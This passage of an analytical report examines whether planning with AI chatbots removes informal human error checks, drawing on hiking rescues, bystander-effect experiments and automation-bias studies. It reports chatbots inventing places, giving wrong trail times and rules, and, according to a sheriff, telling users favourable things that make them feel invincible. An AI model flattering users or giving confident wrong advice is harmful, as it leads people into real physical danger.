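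A New York Times report in the Miami Herald describes an overnight shift at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. When a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, two medical students and a junior doctor turned within seconds to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians. Nicholas Gavin, a more senior emergency doctor, was working the same shift. He later learned that a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors used the app regularly.

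The story shows how quickly doctors turn to AI even when a senior colleague is nearby. It does not show that the three asked Gavin less than they otherwise would have, and he evidently noticed what they were doing. The German interviews also do not show how many conversations the models replaced, since a trainee alone in a practice may have had nobody else to ask.

### Lost conversations before chatbots

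Two older studies measured contact more directly. In *Digitally connected, socially disconnected*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2017) sent students at a Canadian university to find an unfamiliar building 10 to 12 minutes' walk away. They randomly assigned some students to use their smartphones and others to leave their phones behind. Everyone could ask for directions, read campus signs or wander. They ran the experiment twice, with 92 students and then with 182.

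The results were nearly identical both times. More than 80% of the students with phones spoke to nobody on the way, compared with fewer than 10% of those without. Having a phone reduced the average number of people a student spoke to by nearly 90%, from about 2.3 to about 0.3.

The phone also gave better results. In the second experiment, students with phones took about 12 minutes to find the building, and all of them succeeded. Those without phones took about 16 minutes, and 12% of them never found it, even though most had asked someone.

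However, the task could not show what else passers-by might catch. The researchers had chosen the destination, so the students had no bad plan for anyone to correct, and campus buildings do not close overnight because of snow. The measured effect is also close to the largest a phone could have, because the researchers excluded students who were told to use their phones but didn't. People who merely carry a phone may talk to others more often than the students who used one. On the other hand, Kushlev and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how willing strangers are to help, so many people may choose the phone to avoid an unlikely refusal.

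The second study, *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999), examined the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center's switch from film to digital images. When X-rays were on film, doctors often went to the radiology department to see them, and could discuss a case with a radiologist while they were there. After the switch, the rate of in-person consultations fell by 82% for general radiography (mostly ordinary X-rays) and by 44% for cross-sectional imaging (such as CT scans), even though the hospital was producing more images. The main reason was that doctors could now easily call up current and earlier images themselves.

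*Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1998) reports that 98% of the doctors surveyed said images had become easier to get, and that doctors looked at them more often than before. Phone calls or messages may have replaced some of the lost visits, since the 1999 study advised other hospitals to expect more electronic communication. The 82% fall counts only visits, so total contact probably fell by less.

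A later study suggests how much a conversation with a radiologist can add. *Can we talk?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes work by Dickerson and colleagues, who had radiologists and surgeons review 100 cases together in person. The surgeons changed their diagnosis in 43% of cases and their treatment plan in 43%, although they already knew what was in the written reports. The radiologists could ask about the patient's history and how the surgeons meant to use the images. Matthew Davenport, a radiologist on the team, said in AuntMinnie's *Personal touch matters with referring physicians* that the usual process of ordering a scan and reading the report leaves no room for new information that might change a decision.

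The Baltimore study shows that informal contact can fall steeply while the formal check, the radiologist's report, stays in place. Combining it with Dickerson's study does not show that Baltimore's doctors lost a correction in 43% of the missing visits. Dickerson's surgeons chose cases in which they still had a decision to make, so there was more to change than in a typical visit. A changed plan is not always a better one. Dickerson's radiologists also looked at the images again, which might have revealed some of the problems without any conversation.

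### Questions that nobody would have heard

Asking an AI adviser replaces a bystander check only if the planner would otherwise have asked a person. Some planners would have asked nobody, because they were embarrassed or had no one to turn to. Someone facing a scam alone, for example, loses no conversation by asking a chatbot and may get a warning they would not have had. Other planners would have used a search engine or a guidebook, so any loss of contact happened before chatbots arrived.

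Both experiments address this problem by comparing people with and without the technology. Almost all of Kushlev's students asked someone when they had no phone, so the phone did replace conversations. But few travellers today would choose between a chatbot and no phone. Chow's comparison is more realistic, since the participants could do the same office task with or without AI, and it produced a much smaller effect.

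Even if people talk to each other as much as before, AI can reduce the share of work that others see by adding work that nobody discusses. Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not otherwise have been done, which suggests that about 16% of all their work was new. Suppose that colleagues used to hear about half of an engineer's work. If those conversations continue but nobody discusses the new work, the share falls to about 42%. The danger may be small, because much of the extra work was low-stakes additions such as data dashboards. It would be greater if people used AI to take on risky plans that they would once have dropped for lack of help.

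AI may also help by answering routine questions, which leaves colleagues more time for the serious ones. Organisational researchers call the exhaustion from too many requests for help "collaborative overload", and a tired colleague is unlikely to examine a plan closely. The Anthropic employee who depended on the team 80% less still took the last 20% of questions to them, and called that part crucial. If colleagues think about those questions more carefully than they used to, they could catch enough extra errors to make up for some of the lost contact. None of these studies measured whether colleagues give the remaining questions more thought.

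This only works if planners can tell which questions are serious, and a planner with a mistaken belief often cannot. The hiker, for example, thinks she needs a bus time. Repeat prescriptions at the British surgeries were routine too, yet receptionists kept finding discrepancies in the requests. The receptionists would have missed many of them if patients and doctors had sent only the requests that looked difficult.

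In Chow's experiment, the largest drops in involving a colleague were in brainstorming and proofing, where a colleague's judgement is worth more and it is harder to tell whether the AI's answer is good enough. This also fits poorly with the hopeful account, because if AI mainly replaced routine questions, the largest drop should have been in searches for facts. Part of the explanation may be that participants were already least inclined to involve a colleague in a search, so AI had less contact to remove there.

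## What mountain and travel cases show

A hiker who is unsure how much water to carry can phone a ranger station or ask a chatbot. If the trip goes badly wrong, rescuers learn how the hiker planned it and often tell the press. Mountain rescues are therefore some of the best-documented cases of people acting on AI advice. A few reports also record whom the hikers met on the way, which helps identify the step where a bystander check failed.

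### The Mount Shasta rescue

At the end of August 2026, three novice climbers set out for the summit of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California. They had planned the trip with AI, YouTube and a popular smartphone app, according to Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, which draws on a US Forest Service press release. The AI was Google's chatbot Gemini. In ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the county sheriff's office says the men relied on it heavily for the route and for what to pack. The two reports give this timeline:

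| Time | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 8,400 ft | The men left camp with food and water for an eight-hour climb |
| 1 p.m. | 11,000 ft | An hour after the recommended turnaround time, they debated turning back and went on |
| 3 p.m. | 12,800 ft | They rested at Mushroom Rock and spoke to two other climbing groups |
| 7 p.m. | 14,179 ft | They reached the summit |
| 8 p.m. | Descending | They phoned for directions |
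| Midnight | 11,000 ft | They stopped for the night in Mud Creek Canyon, far off the route |

During the descent, the phone they were using to navigate died, and one man fell and injured his knee. Rangers reached them at 9:30 on Monday morning. Strong winds prevented a helicopter from lifting them out, so they walked down with the rangers.

The conversation at Mushroom Rock was a bystander check. One group advised the three men to turn around, so contact, detection and speaking all happened, and the check failed at heeding. But the other group encouraged them to continue. The men were not feeling great, but they had been climbing for 12 hours and now had a stranger's support for carrying on. The interception formula doesn't account for the possibility that one bystander could cancel another's warning.

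Either group could have predicted the late finish by asking when the men had left camp. The men had climbed 4,400 feet in 12 hours. At that pace, the remaining 1,379 feet would take almost four more hours, so they would reach the summit at about 6:45 p.m. with the whole descent still ahead. The reports don't record whether anyone asked.

They also don't say that the men mentioned Gemini at Mushroom Rock, so the case is weak evidence that AI advice made them disregard the warning. Hikers ignore such warnings without AI too. North Shore News (2025) describes three 18-year-olds who got lost near Vancouver, called for help and then found the trail again. A search manager advised them to turn back, but they continued towards a summit and had to be rescued. The report gives no sign that they used AI.

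AI advice may have mattered more before the Shasta trip. The sheriff's office recommends phoning the local ranger station before a climb, and none of the accounts mentions such a call. A ranger who heard three novices ask about water would probably have asked about their timing too, and told them to turn back by noon. If the men consulted Gemini instead of phoning, the check failed because no ranger heard their plan. But they might not have phoned even without Gemini. In *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026), Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, says that plenty of people arrive unprepared or having done no research. He gave these three credit for trying, but thought they "kind of turned their brains off".

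Officials disagreed about how bad the advice was. The sheriff's office called the men's reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to bring far too little food and water. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, Meyers said the advice "wasn't terrible information" and also blamed the men's poor mountain sense and bad decisions.

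Both views can be right. The supplies may have been adequate for an eight-hour climb, but the men did not get back to camp for 36 hours. The accounts do not make clear who came up with the eight-hour estimate. If the men gave Gemini that figure, its packing advice may have been a sensible response to their own mistake. A ranger who saw how inexperienced they were might have questioned the estimate.

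Meyers also said that relying on AI could make inexperienced hikers a bit too confident. Complex quoted Sheriff Jeremiah Larue as saying that AI tends to give people favourable information and make them feel invincible. "Go talk to actual people," he advised. If the two officials are right, AI advice could make hikers less likely to heed bystanders' warnings, even when the advice itself is reasonable. But these are their impressions after a rescue, and nobody measured the climbers' confidence.

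### A campsite and a map

Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio about two other incidents involving AI that year, neither of which required a rescue. In one, a woman who had camped where camping was prohibited told the rangers, "Well, ChatGPT said I could camp here." Peterson adds that her tent was near a "No Camping" sign.

This is the clearest example among the Shasta cases of someone using AI advice to resist a correction. The sign and the rangers both gave her the right information, but she insisted that the chatbot's advice entitled her to stay. Campers could always cite a guidebook or a friend, so ChatGPT may only have been a new excuse. The rangers had a duty to enforce the rule, so this was formal oversight. A fellow camper with no authority would probably have found it harder to persuade her.

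In the other incident, rangers met a man wandering around a trailhead with a printed AI-generated map. It showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Meyers called it "terrible, like really bad". The rangers may have intercepted the error, though neither account includes what they told the man or where he went next.

The map was easy to check because it was on paper and the mountain was in view. The Shasta climbers' error, carrying too little food and water, was harder to see because the supplies were in their packs. A passing climber would have had to ask about them.

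### Errors made after the last conversation

In October 2026 a helicopter crew rescued Bryce Gowryluk, a 16-year-old hiker, from a ledge on Crown Mountain near Vancouver. Haro (2026) first reported in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* that Gowryluk had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a route after taking a gondola up the neighbouring mountain, and that it had sent him off course. Two days later, in Haro's *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*, Gowryluk said he had spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had then turned onto an unmarked route by accident.

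On that account, someone who heard his plan in the gondola would have found no error in the route. They could have questioned whether he should go alone, but they could not have foreseen the wrong turn. He needed to meet someone at the turn or soon after it. InternetUA's *16-річний хлопець довірився ШІ та застряг на краю прірви* (2026), retelling a New York Times report, says that other hikers gave him a granola bar and a foil blanket before the helicopter came, but by then he was already stuck. The same article says he had planned the route with Claude and would never again use AI to choose one, so Claude's part in the route remains uncertain.

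A rescue in Poland's Tatra Mountains three months earlier fits the theory of misleading AI advice better. Brent (2026), in *A.I leads Polish hikers astray*, writes that two hikers heading for the Five Lakes Valley asked ChatGPT for a faster way. It directed them below a peak called Niebieska Turnia, onto a steep, exposed traverse that requires scrambling. They could not go forwards or back, and a helicopter had to evacuate them.

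The hikers were probably Lithuanian, although Brent's headline describes them as Polish. WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026) reports that they were Lithuanian, citing the mountain rescue service's summary. The Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas agrees in *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026) and adds that they were trying to shorten their route.

None of these accounts mentions anyone who heard the new plan. If the hikers asked for the shortcut while already walking, as Brent's version suggests, a hotel clerk or hut warden who had approved their original route that morning could not have helped. A phone lets people change a plan after the last person who might have checked it is out of reach. So does a paper map, but a hiker who can't find an obvious shortcut on one may well stay on the path.

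After the rescue, the journalist Agnieszka Kaszuba went to the Tatras and tested what a knowledgeable person would notice. In WP Turystyka's *Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (2026), she describes asking Gemini to plan a November day hike on the Slovak side. It produced a 14 to 15 km route with five to six hours of walking, a lunch stop and a packing list. It also accounted for seasonal trail closures and a maintenance break on the cable cars.

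Kaszuba knew the area in every season and thought the times suited summer. With snow and ice on the trails, she would have allowed almost eight hours for the walk, not counting breaks. Gemini had suggested leaving at 8 a.m., and the sun set before 4 p.m., so by her estimate even a hiker who took none would barely finish in daylight. Slovakia's mountain rescue service also rated conditions as bad and warned of very strong wind higher up.

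A first-time visitor could easily have missed the problem, because so much of the plan was correct. The test therefore supports the idea that local knowledge helps people catch errors, but it involved only one plan and one expert, who was already looking for faults. A bystander glancing at the same screen in a hotel lobby might have seen the closures and the packing list and assumed the times were right too.

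### Places that do not exist

Some AI errors practically force the planner to talk to a local. In January 2026, CNN reported on an Australian tour company whose website carried an AI-generated article recommending nonexistent hot springs at Weldborough, a remote settlement in Tasmania. Some people came looking for the springs and had to be told by Kristy Probert, who runs the local hotel, that there were none, while others phoned her first.

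All four steps worked in these cases. A visitor who can't find a hot spring has to ask somebody, any resident knows the answer, and nobody has much reason to argue. The callers learned the truth before they travelled, but the visitors had already made the drive. Nothing similar prompted the Tatra hikers to ask for help, because the traverse existed and they could walk onto it.

Brent also mentions an invented "sacred canyon" in Peru, which the BBC reported on in 2025. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company, overheard two tourists in a rural town discussing their plan to hike to the canyon without a guide. They showed him a screenshot describing it. He recognised that the name combined two unrelated places and that the canyon did not exist. He told the BBC that an error like this could leave people at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal.

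Gongora Meza was a true bystander, and he could step in because the tourists still discussed the hike aloud even though they had used AI to plan it. They were also lucky that he was the one who overheard them, since most people would not have known that the canyon was imaginary.

### Earlier accidents with navigation devices

Drivers were following bad directions long before chatbots. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected detailed news reports of 158 catastrophic incidents involving personal navigation technology and sorted them by theme and by the technology's role. Missing data about road characteristics contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. Their proposed remedies included taking weather into account, mapping the rules about where people may go, and giving clearer spoken and visual instructions in complicated places.

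In similar chatbot cases, Gemini gave summer walking times for an icy trail, and ChatGPT apparently got a camping rule wrong. Map apps also continue to mislead hikers. OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023) describes a hiker near Vancouver who became stranded after following a nonexistent trail shown on Google Maps. Steacy's *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours* (2026) reports that in July 2026, rescuers in British Columbia warned against using Google Maps in the backcountry after helping hikers off an extremely challenging trail.

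Because these accidents are so alike, it is hard to tell how much chatbots have added to the danger. A hiker who follows a chatbot's bad route today might have followed a map app's bad route five years ago. Chatbots may have had a larger effect on bystander checks, by widening the range of questions people can settle without asking anyone. A navigation device mainly replaces asking for directions, while a chatbot can also answer questions about food, permits, camping and when to turn back, which hikers could otherwise take to a ranger station.

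Lin and colleagues drew their 158 incidents from news reports of disasters, so the incidents can't show how often navigation devices lead to disaster. Their categories describe how the technology contributed, but not how often a passenger or a local could have stopped the driver, or tried to.

### Visitor surveys and rescue counts

AI use among visitors seems to have grown quickly. Chip Jenkins, the superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had risen from zero to 26% in about a year. Some visitors had surely used chatbots before then, so the zero may partly reflect how the park asked the question. Travel information also includes restaurants and hotels, so the share who planned a hike with AI is probably lower than 26%.

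Rescues have not obviously increased. Meyers's office averages a dozen a year, and he expected 2026 to be an average year. Peterson's figures for search and rescue calls in Wyoming are:

| Year | Calls |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 377 |
| 2025 | 466 |
| 2026, to about late October | 312 |

The last figure covers only part of 2026, so the fall is smaller than it looks. Wyoming has averaged roughly seven calls a week so far in 2026. It would need about 15 a week for the rest of the year to match 2025, so 2026 will very probably finish lower. But if calls continue at the current rate, the total will be about 385, slightly more than in 2024.

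These numbers are some evidence against a dramatic rise in accidents, but a serious problem could easily go unnoticed in them. If 26% of Shasta's climbers used AI and it doubled their risk of needing rescue, the expected number of rescues would rise from 12 to about 15. Chance alone often moves a count of 12 up or down by three, so a year with 12 rescues would not rule out a doubling of risk. In Wyoming, the same assumptions would raise calls by 26%. Calls rose by 24% between 2024 and 2025, even though, by Jenkins's account, hardly any Grand Teton visitors reported using AI for most of that time.

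Even a large, lasting increase in rescue calls can have several causes. According to Axios' *How to stay safe in the backcountry* (2026), the Crag Rats, a rescue team in Oregon, answered fewer than a dozen calls a year until about 2013 and now average around 50. Their medical director links the increase to people seeking out remote places they have seen on social media. Jim Moss, a lawyer and rescue volunteer in Colorado, told Peterson that two decades of media encouragement have also put many more people outdoors. More visitors would mean more rescues even if each visitor were as careful as before.

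### Why news reports cannot give a rate

News reports do not show how many AI users got home safely. Like hospital charts, they also leave out many successful checks, so failed checks can outnumber successful ones in the news whatever the true proportion. The Peruvian case is known because the person who stepped in spoke to a journalist afterward.

Reporters are also more likely to cover an accident if it involves AI. Peterson notes that stories about Gowryluk's use of Claude went viral across Canada and the United States, although he had also used two ordinary map tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents that relies on such coverage. Its entries include *Man Lost in Mountain After Following Faulty AI Navigation Advice in China*, about a hiker in Ningbo, and *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT*, about two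 hikers near Vancouver. The database also counts the Google Maps error on Mount Fromme as an AI incident, so its total depends on how broadly it defines AI.

Dividing the known AI cases by the number of rescues can be misleadingly reassuring. The Tatra service helped 55 people in the first week of July, according to WP Wiadomości's *Posłuchali rady AI. TOPR musiał ewakuować ich śmigłowcem* (2026), and the two hikers who followed AI directions were less than 4% of them. On Shasta, one AI-related rescue is about 8% of the dozen in a typical year. If 26% of hikers used AI, AI users would seem to need rescuing less often than other people. But rescuers may not ask everyone how they planned their trip, and injured people may not think to mention a chatbot. The 26% also comes from a different park and a broader question.

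### What a proper comparison would need

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask both people who needed rescue and people who safely completed the same route in similar conditions which planning tools they used. They would also have to account for experience, because if novices use chatbots more than experts do, AI users will have more accidents even if the advice is harmless. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center already publishes incident narratives, so rangers there could add the question to their interviews after a rescue.

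One mountain has too few rescues for this study. If 26% of safe hikers use AI, researchers would need roughly 150 rescued parties and 150 safe ones for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of rescue among AI users. At a dozen rescues a year, Shasta would take more than 12 years to reach 150. Wyoming has enough rescue calls to get there in a year, provided that most involve hikers and that rescuers consistently ask about AI use.

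Such a study could show whether AI users get into more trouble, but not whether they have lost bystander checks. For that, researchers would have to ask both groups whom they spoke to before and during the trip, whether anyone objected to the plan, and how they responded. They would also have to find people who changed their plans after a warning, because those people may neither reach the summit nor need a rescue. Interviewers at the trailhead could ask hikers about their plans and speak to them again when they come down.

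Rescues are rare, so the interviewers would do better to also record a more common sign of trouble, such as climbing on after the recommended turnaround time. On Shasta, they could then compare how often AI users and other climbers keep climbing after noon, and how often each group turns back when a stranger tells them to.

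## Why onlookers stay silent when a machine has advised

Someone who notices an error in another person's plan still has to decide to mention it. One group at Mushroom Rock told the Shasta climbers to turn around. But the clerk at the Clover surgery, who knew that addictive drugs should generally not be on the repeat list, said nothing to the doctors. Psychologists have studied this kind of silence since the 1960s, mostly in emergencies. There is less research on whether people also leave problems to a machine.

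### Diffusion of responsibility

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese and that none of them had phoned the police. Later work has questioned the story, but the report prompted a famous experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York students in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent.

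Some students believed that they alone could hear him. Others believed that one or four other people could also hear him, but could not tell what those people were doing.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one of that many would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
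| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which Darley and Latané also used, to the percentages in the second. Each student in the largest group was so much less likely to act that the victim was no more likely to get help from five listeners than from one. Help from five would also have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had helped, while none of those who believed that four others were listening had acted.

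Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a person might hold back when others are present: the duty to help is shared, the blame for not helping is shared, and somebody else may already have acted. The students who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping but were still torn between guilt and the fear of making fools of themselves.

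Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said it had made no difference to them. If people can't tell that the presence of others affects them, interviews with silent bystanders will not reveal it.

### What street cameras recorded

In a larger crowd, each person can be less likely to act while the chance that somebody acts stays the same or rises. The experiment therefore does not show that a victim in a crowd will get no help, though it is often read that way. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

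An average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so about three-quarters still held back. But with 16 people present, a victim can get help even when most of them do nothing.

A planner usually can't rely on a group of bystanders. The hiker may mention the pass to only one clerk, and if the clerk says nothing, there are no 15 others to make up for it. People in the street could also see the fight and each other's reactions, whereas a bad plan looks much like a good one until someone thinks about it. The footage is therefore good evidence that people will take trouble, and even some risk, to help strangers, but weaker evidence that they will correct a stranger's route.

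Philpot and colleagues also cite an earlier study of official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in only 10.8% of assaults. Their own study covered different kinds of incident, but they think such files undercount intervention, much as hospital charts leave out errors that a nurse caught early.

### Whether a machine counts as an onlooker

The other listeners in the intercom experiment were tape recordings, which made the students less likely to help even though the recordings could not help anyone. An AI adviser could likewise make a hotel clerk less likely to speak up if the clerk assumes that the app has already checked for snow.

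Suppose a machine's involvement discourages a bystander as much as one extra listener discouraged the students, whose response rate fell from 85% to 62%. The same proportional drop would lower the chance of speaking in the earlier invented example from 0.7 to 0.51, and each bystander would catch about 9% of bad plans instead of 12.6%.

However, the clerk may not think of an app as a fellow onlooker. It is also not clear that a better-qualified onlooker makes people more passive. In one version of the intercom experiment, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard this still reported the seizure, although five is too few to support a firm conclusion.

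The most direct evidence that people hand responsibility to a machine comes from research for NASA by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They steered, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when they needed to respond. It failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18.

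Students filled in a questionnaire after the task, and those who agreed most strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors. Diffusion of responsibility predicts this, but students who felt they had done badly may have been looking for an excuse. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

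### Two people and a machine

Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first misses, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, a pilot flew and pressed all the buttons while a co-pilot did multiplication problems and helped watch the instruments. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Everyone knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always correct.

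Pairs did no better than people alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times.

Because only the pilot could press the buttons, a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot. The results do not show how often co-pilots noticed an error and kept quiet, and the multiplication problems may have kept them from looking. Warning participants about automation bias beforehand helped a little. Those who were warned followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

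Later experiments in Berlin measured how often people checked automated diagnoses. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber, and participants could click to check the diagnosis against the raw data. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

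Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked about 112, and people with a partner about 85. Together, the two partners covered 125. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as often as people working alone and had independently chosen which diagnoses to check. The difference between pairs and people working alone (125 versus 112) was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

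Social loafing is the drop in individual effort when people share a task. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found it in an automation monitoring task with 46 participants, who also became more likely to miss a surprise failure. In two later experiments, Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people who shared the job caught 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, so a pair together did no better than one person.

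The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs caught more failures than individuals. This suggests people check less when nobody will know who missed the problem. The hotel clerk is in that position, because nobody will ask what he said to the hiker at breakfast if she gets stuck in the snow.

### Inspecting parts after a robot

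In the chemical plant, people left checks to another person. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked whether people would also leave them to a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed.

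The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but it left five defects unmarked in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2.

The two groups spent about the same time on each image, uncovered about the same amount of it, and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

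The robot group might instead have missed more defects only because they weren't used to seeing unmarked ones. Research on baggage screening and mammograms has found that people are worse at spotting things they rarely come across. By the last quarter, the students working alone had been finding defects for about an hour, while those in the robot group had gone through 240 images without coming across an unmarked defect.

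The same could happen to the clerk. If good AI advice means that most hikers have sound plans, he will hear fewer bad ones and may stop expecting them, which would weaken his check however responsible he feels.

Knowing the first person's verdict can also reduce the effort a second person puts into checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had pairs of people inspect images modelled on mammograms, one person after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors had, while those who could not see the marks showed no sign of loafing.

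A clerk who hears only that a hiker plans to cross a pass is like an inspector looking at an unmarked image. If the hiker adds that the pass is open according to ChatGPT, the clerk is like an inspector who has seen a machine's marks on the image. He may then think less about the route than if she had just asked him about it.

Even so, a second check can be worth having when it has become much less effective. Pairs who could see each other's marks found more targets than people working alone. The robot's marks helped too. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects, which left students in that group only five to find, while students working alone found about 80% of the defects.

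### An overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a nurse at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, gave a teenager, Pablo Garcia, about 39 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. *The Overdose*, an extract from the physician Robert Wachter's 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*, reconstructs the case from his interviews with those involved. The case shows how someone can find a machine's output odd and still let it pass, although it involved ordinary hospital software rather than AI advice, and everyone in it had a duty to check.

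Garcia normally took one 160 mg tablet at a time. Because he weighed only 38.6 kg, the hospital's rules required his doctor to order the drug by weight. The dose came to 193 mg, which matched no tablet, so the pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead. The doctor typed 160 into a form that was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by Garcia's weight, and the order became 38½ tablets.

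| Who or what handled the order | What was visible | Why it went through |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The number 160, then an overdose alert | It was the number the pharmacist had asked for, and alerts were usually false alarms |
| Pharmacist | A corrected order, with another alert | It seemed to be the correction the pharmacist had requested |
| Dispensing robot | An approved order for 38½ tablets | It packed whatever the order specified |
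| Nurse | A large pile of tablets | A doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and the barcodes matched it |

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had the best chance of noticing the mistake, because it was now visible as a pile of pills. She found the quantity strange, but Garcia had a rare disease and the hospital was known for unusual treatments, so a strange dose was possible. When she scanned the packets, the computer showed them as correct.

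The scan could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, not that the order suited the patient. Levitt's assurances from the doctor, the pharmacist and the computer all depended on the same mistyped entry, though they seemed separate. A phone call asking whether Garcia really needed 38½ tablets would probably have exposed the mistake.

According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the pills filled half a cup. Hours after swallowing them, Garcia had a major seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived. When Wachter asked Levitt what she had been thinking as she gave him the pills, she said "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", then stopped and began to cry.

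Her answer suggests that by then she no longer had an objection to hold back. The earlier approvals and the scan had given her an explanation for the strange dose, and she had accepted it. If that is typical, encouraging people to speak up will not be enough, because those who most need the encouragement will think they have nothing to say.

Wachter wrote, in a passage quoted in Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read*, that this chain of events could never have happened with paper records. That seems right about this slip, since a doctor writing by hand would probably have put "160 mg". But paper was not necessarily safer overall, given how many ordering errors Leape and colleagues recorded in Boston in the 1990s.

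### Speaking up against AI advice

None of these studies tests a bystander like the hotel clerk, who has no duty to check and hears that someone else's plan came from an AI adviser. Skitka's students and the Berlin participants had instructions to monitor, and the San Francisco staff had professional duties. Most of the experiments also measured whether people noticed an error, not whether they would mention one they had noticed. The studies are therefore weaker evidence that a machine keeps people quiet than that it makes them look less carefully.

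A fairly simple experiment could test whether onlookers miss the error or notice it and stay silent. Researchers could send actors to hotel desks with the same flawed route and have them say it came from a chatbot, a guidebook or their own reading of a map. The researchers would record which clerks objected, then ask the silent ones whether they had seen the problem. If clerks noticed it equally often in every case but mentioned it less often when told that a chatbot had chosen the route, the chatbot's involvement would be keeping some of them silent.

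Either result is plausible. The students in Darley and Latané's experiments were afraid of looking foolish, and a clerk who has heard that chatbots are usually right may feel the same about contradicting one.

On the other hand, an app has no feelings to hurt. The Clover clerk who kept quiet about addictive drugs would have had to criticise doctors she worked with every day. A hotel clerk who tells a hiker that her app must be out of date is criticising only the software. Some people may find that easier than telling a guest that she has misread her map.

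## Why planners disregard a warning

A warning prevents harm only if the planner acts on it. The Shasta climbers kept going after one group at Mushroom Rock told them to turn around. Hikers ignored strangers' warnings long before chatbots existed, so the question is whether people are harder to persuade when a machine's output supports their plan. In an unusually well-documented case from 1995, people on a cruise ship trusted a machine over the evidence around them.

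### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. According to the official US investigation report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver lost its satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

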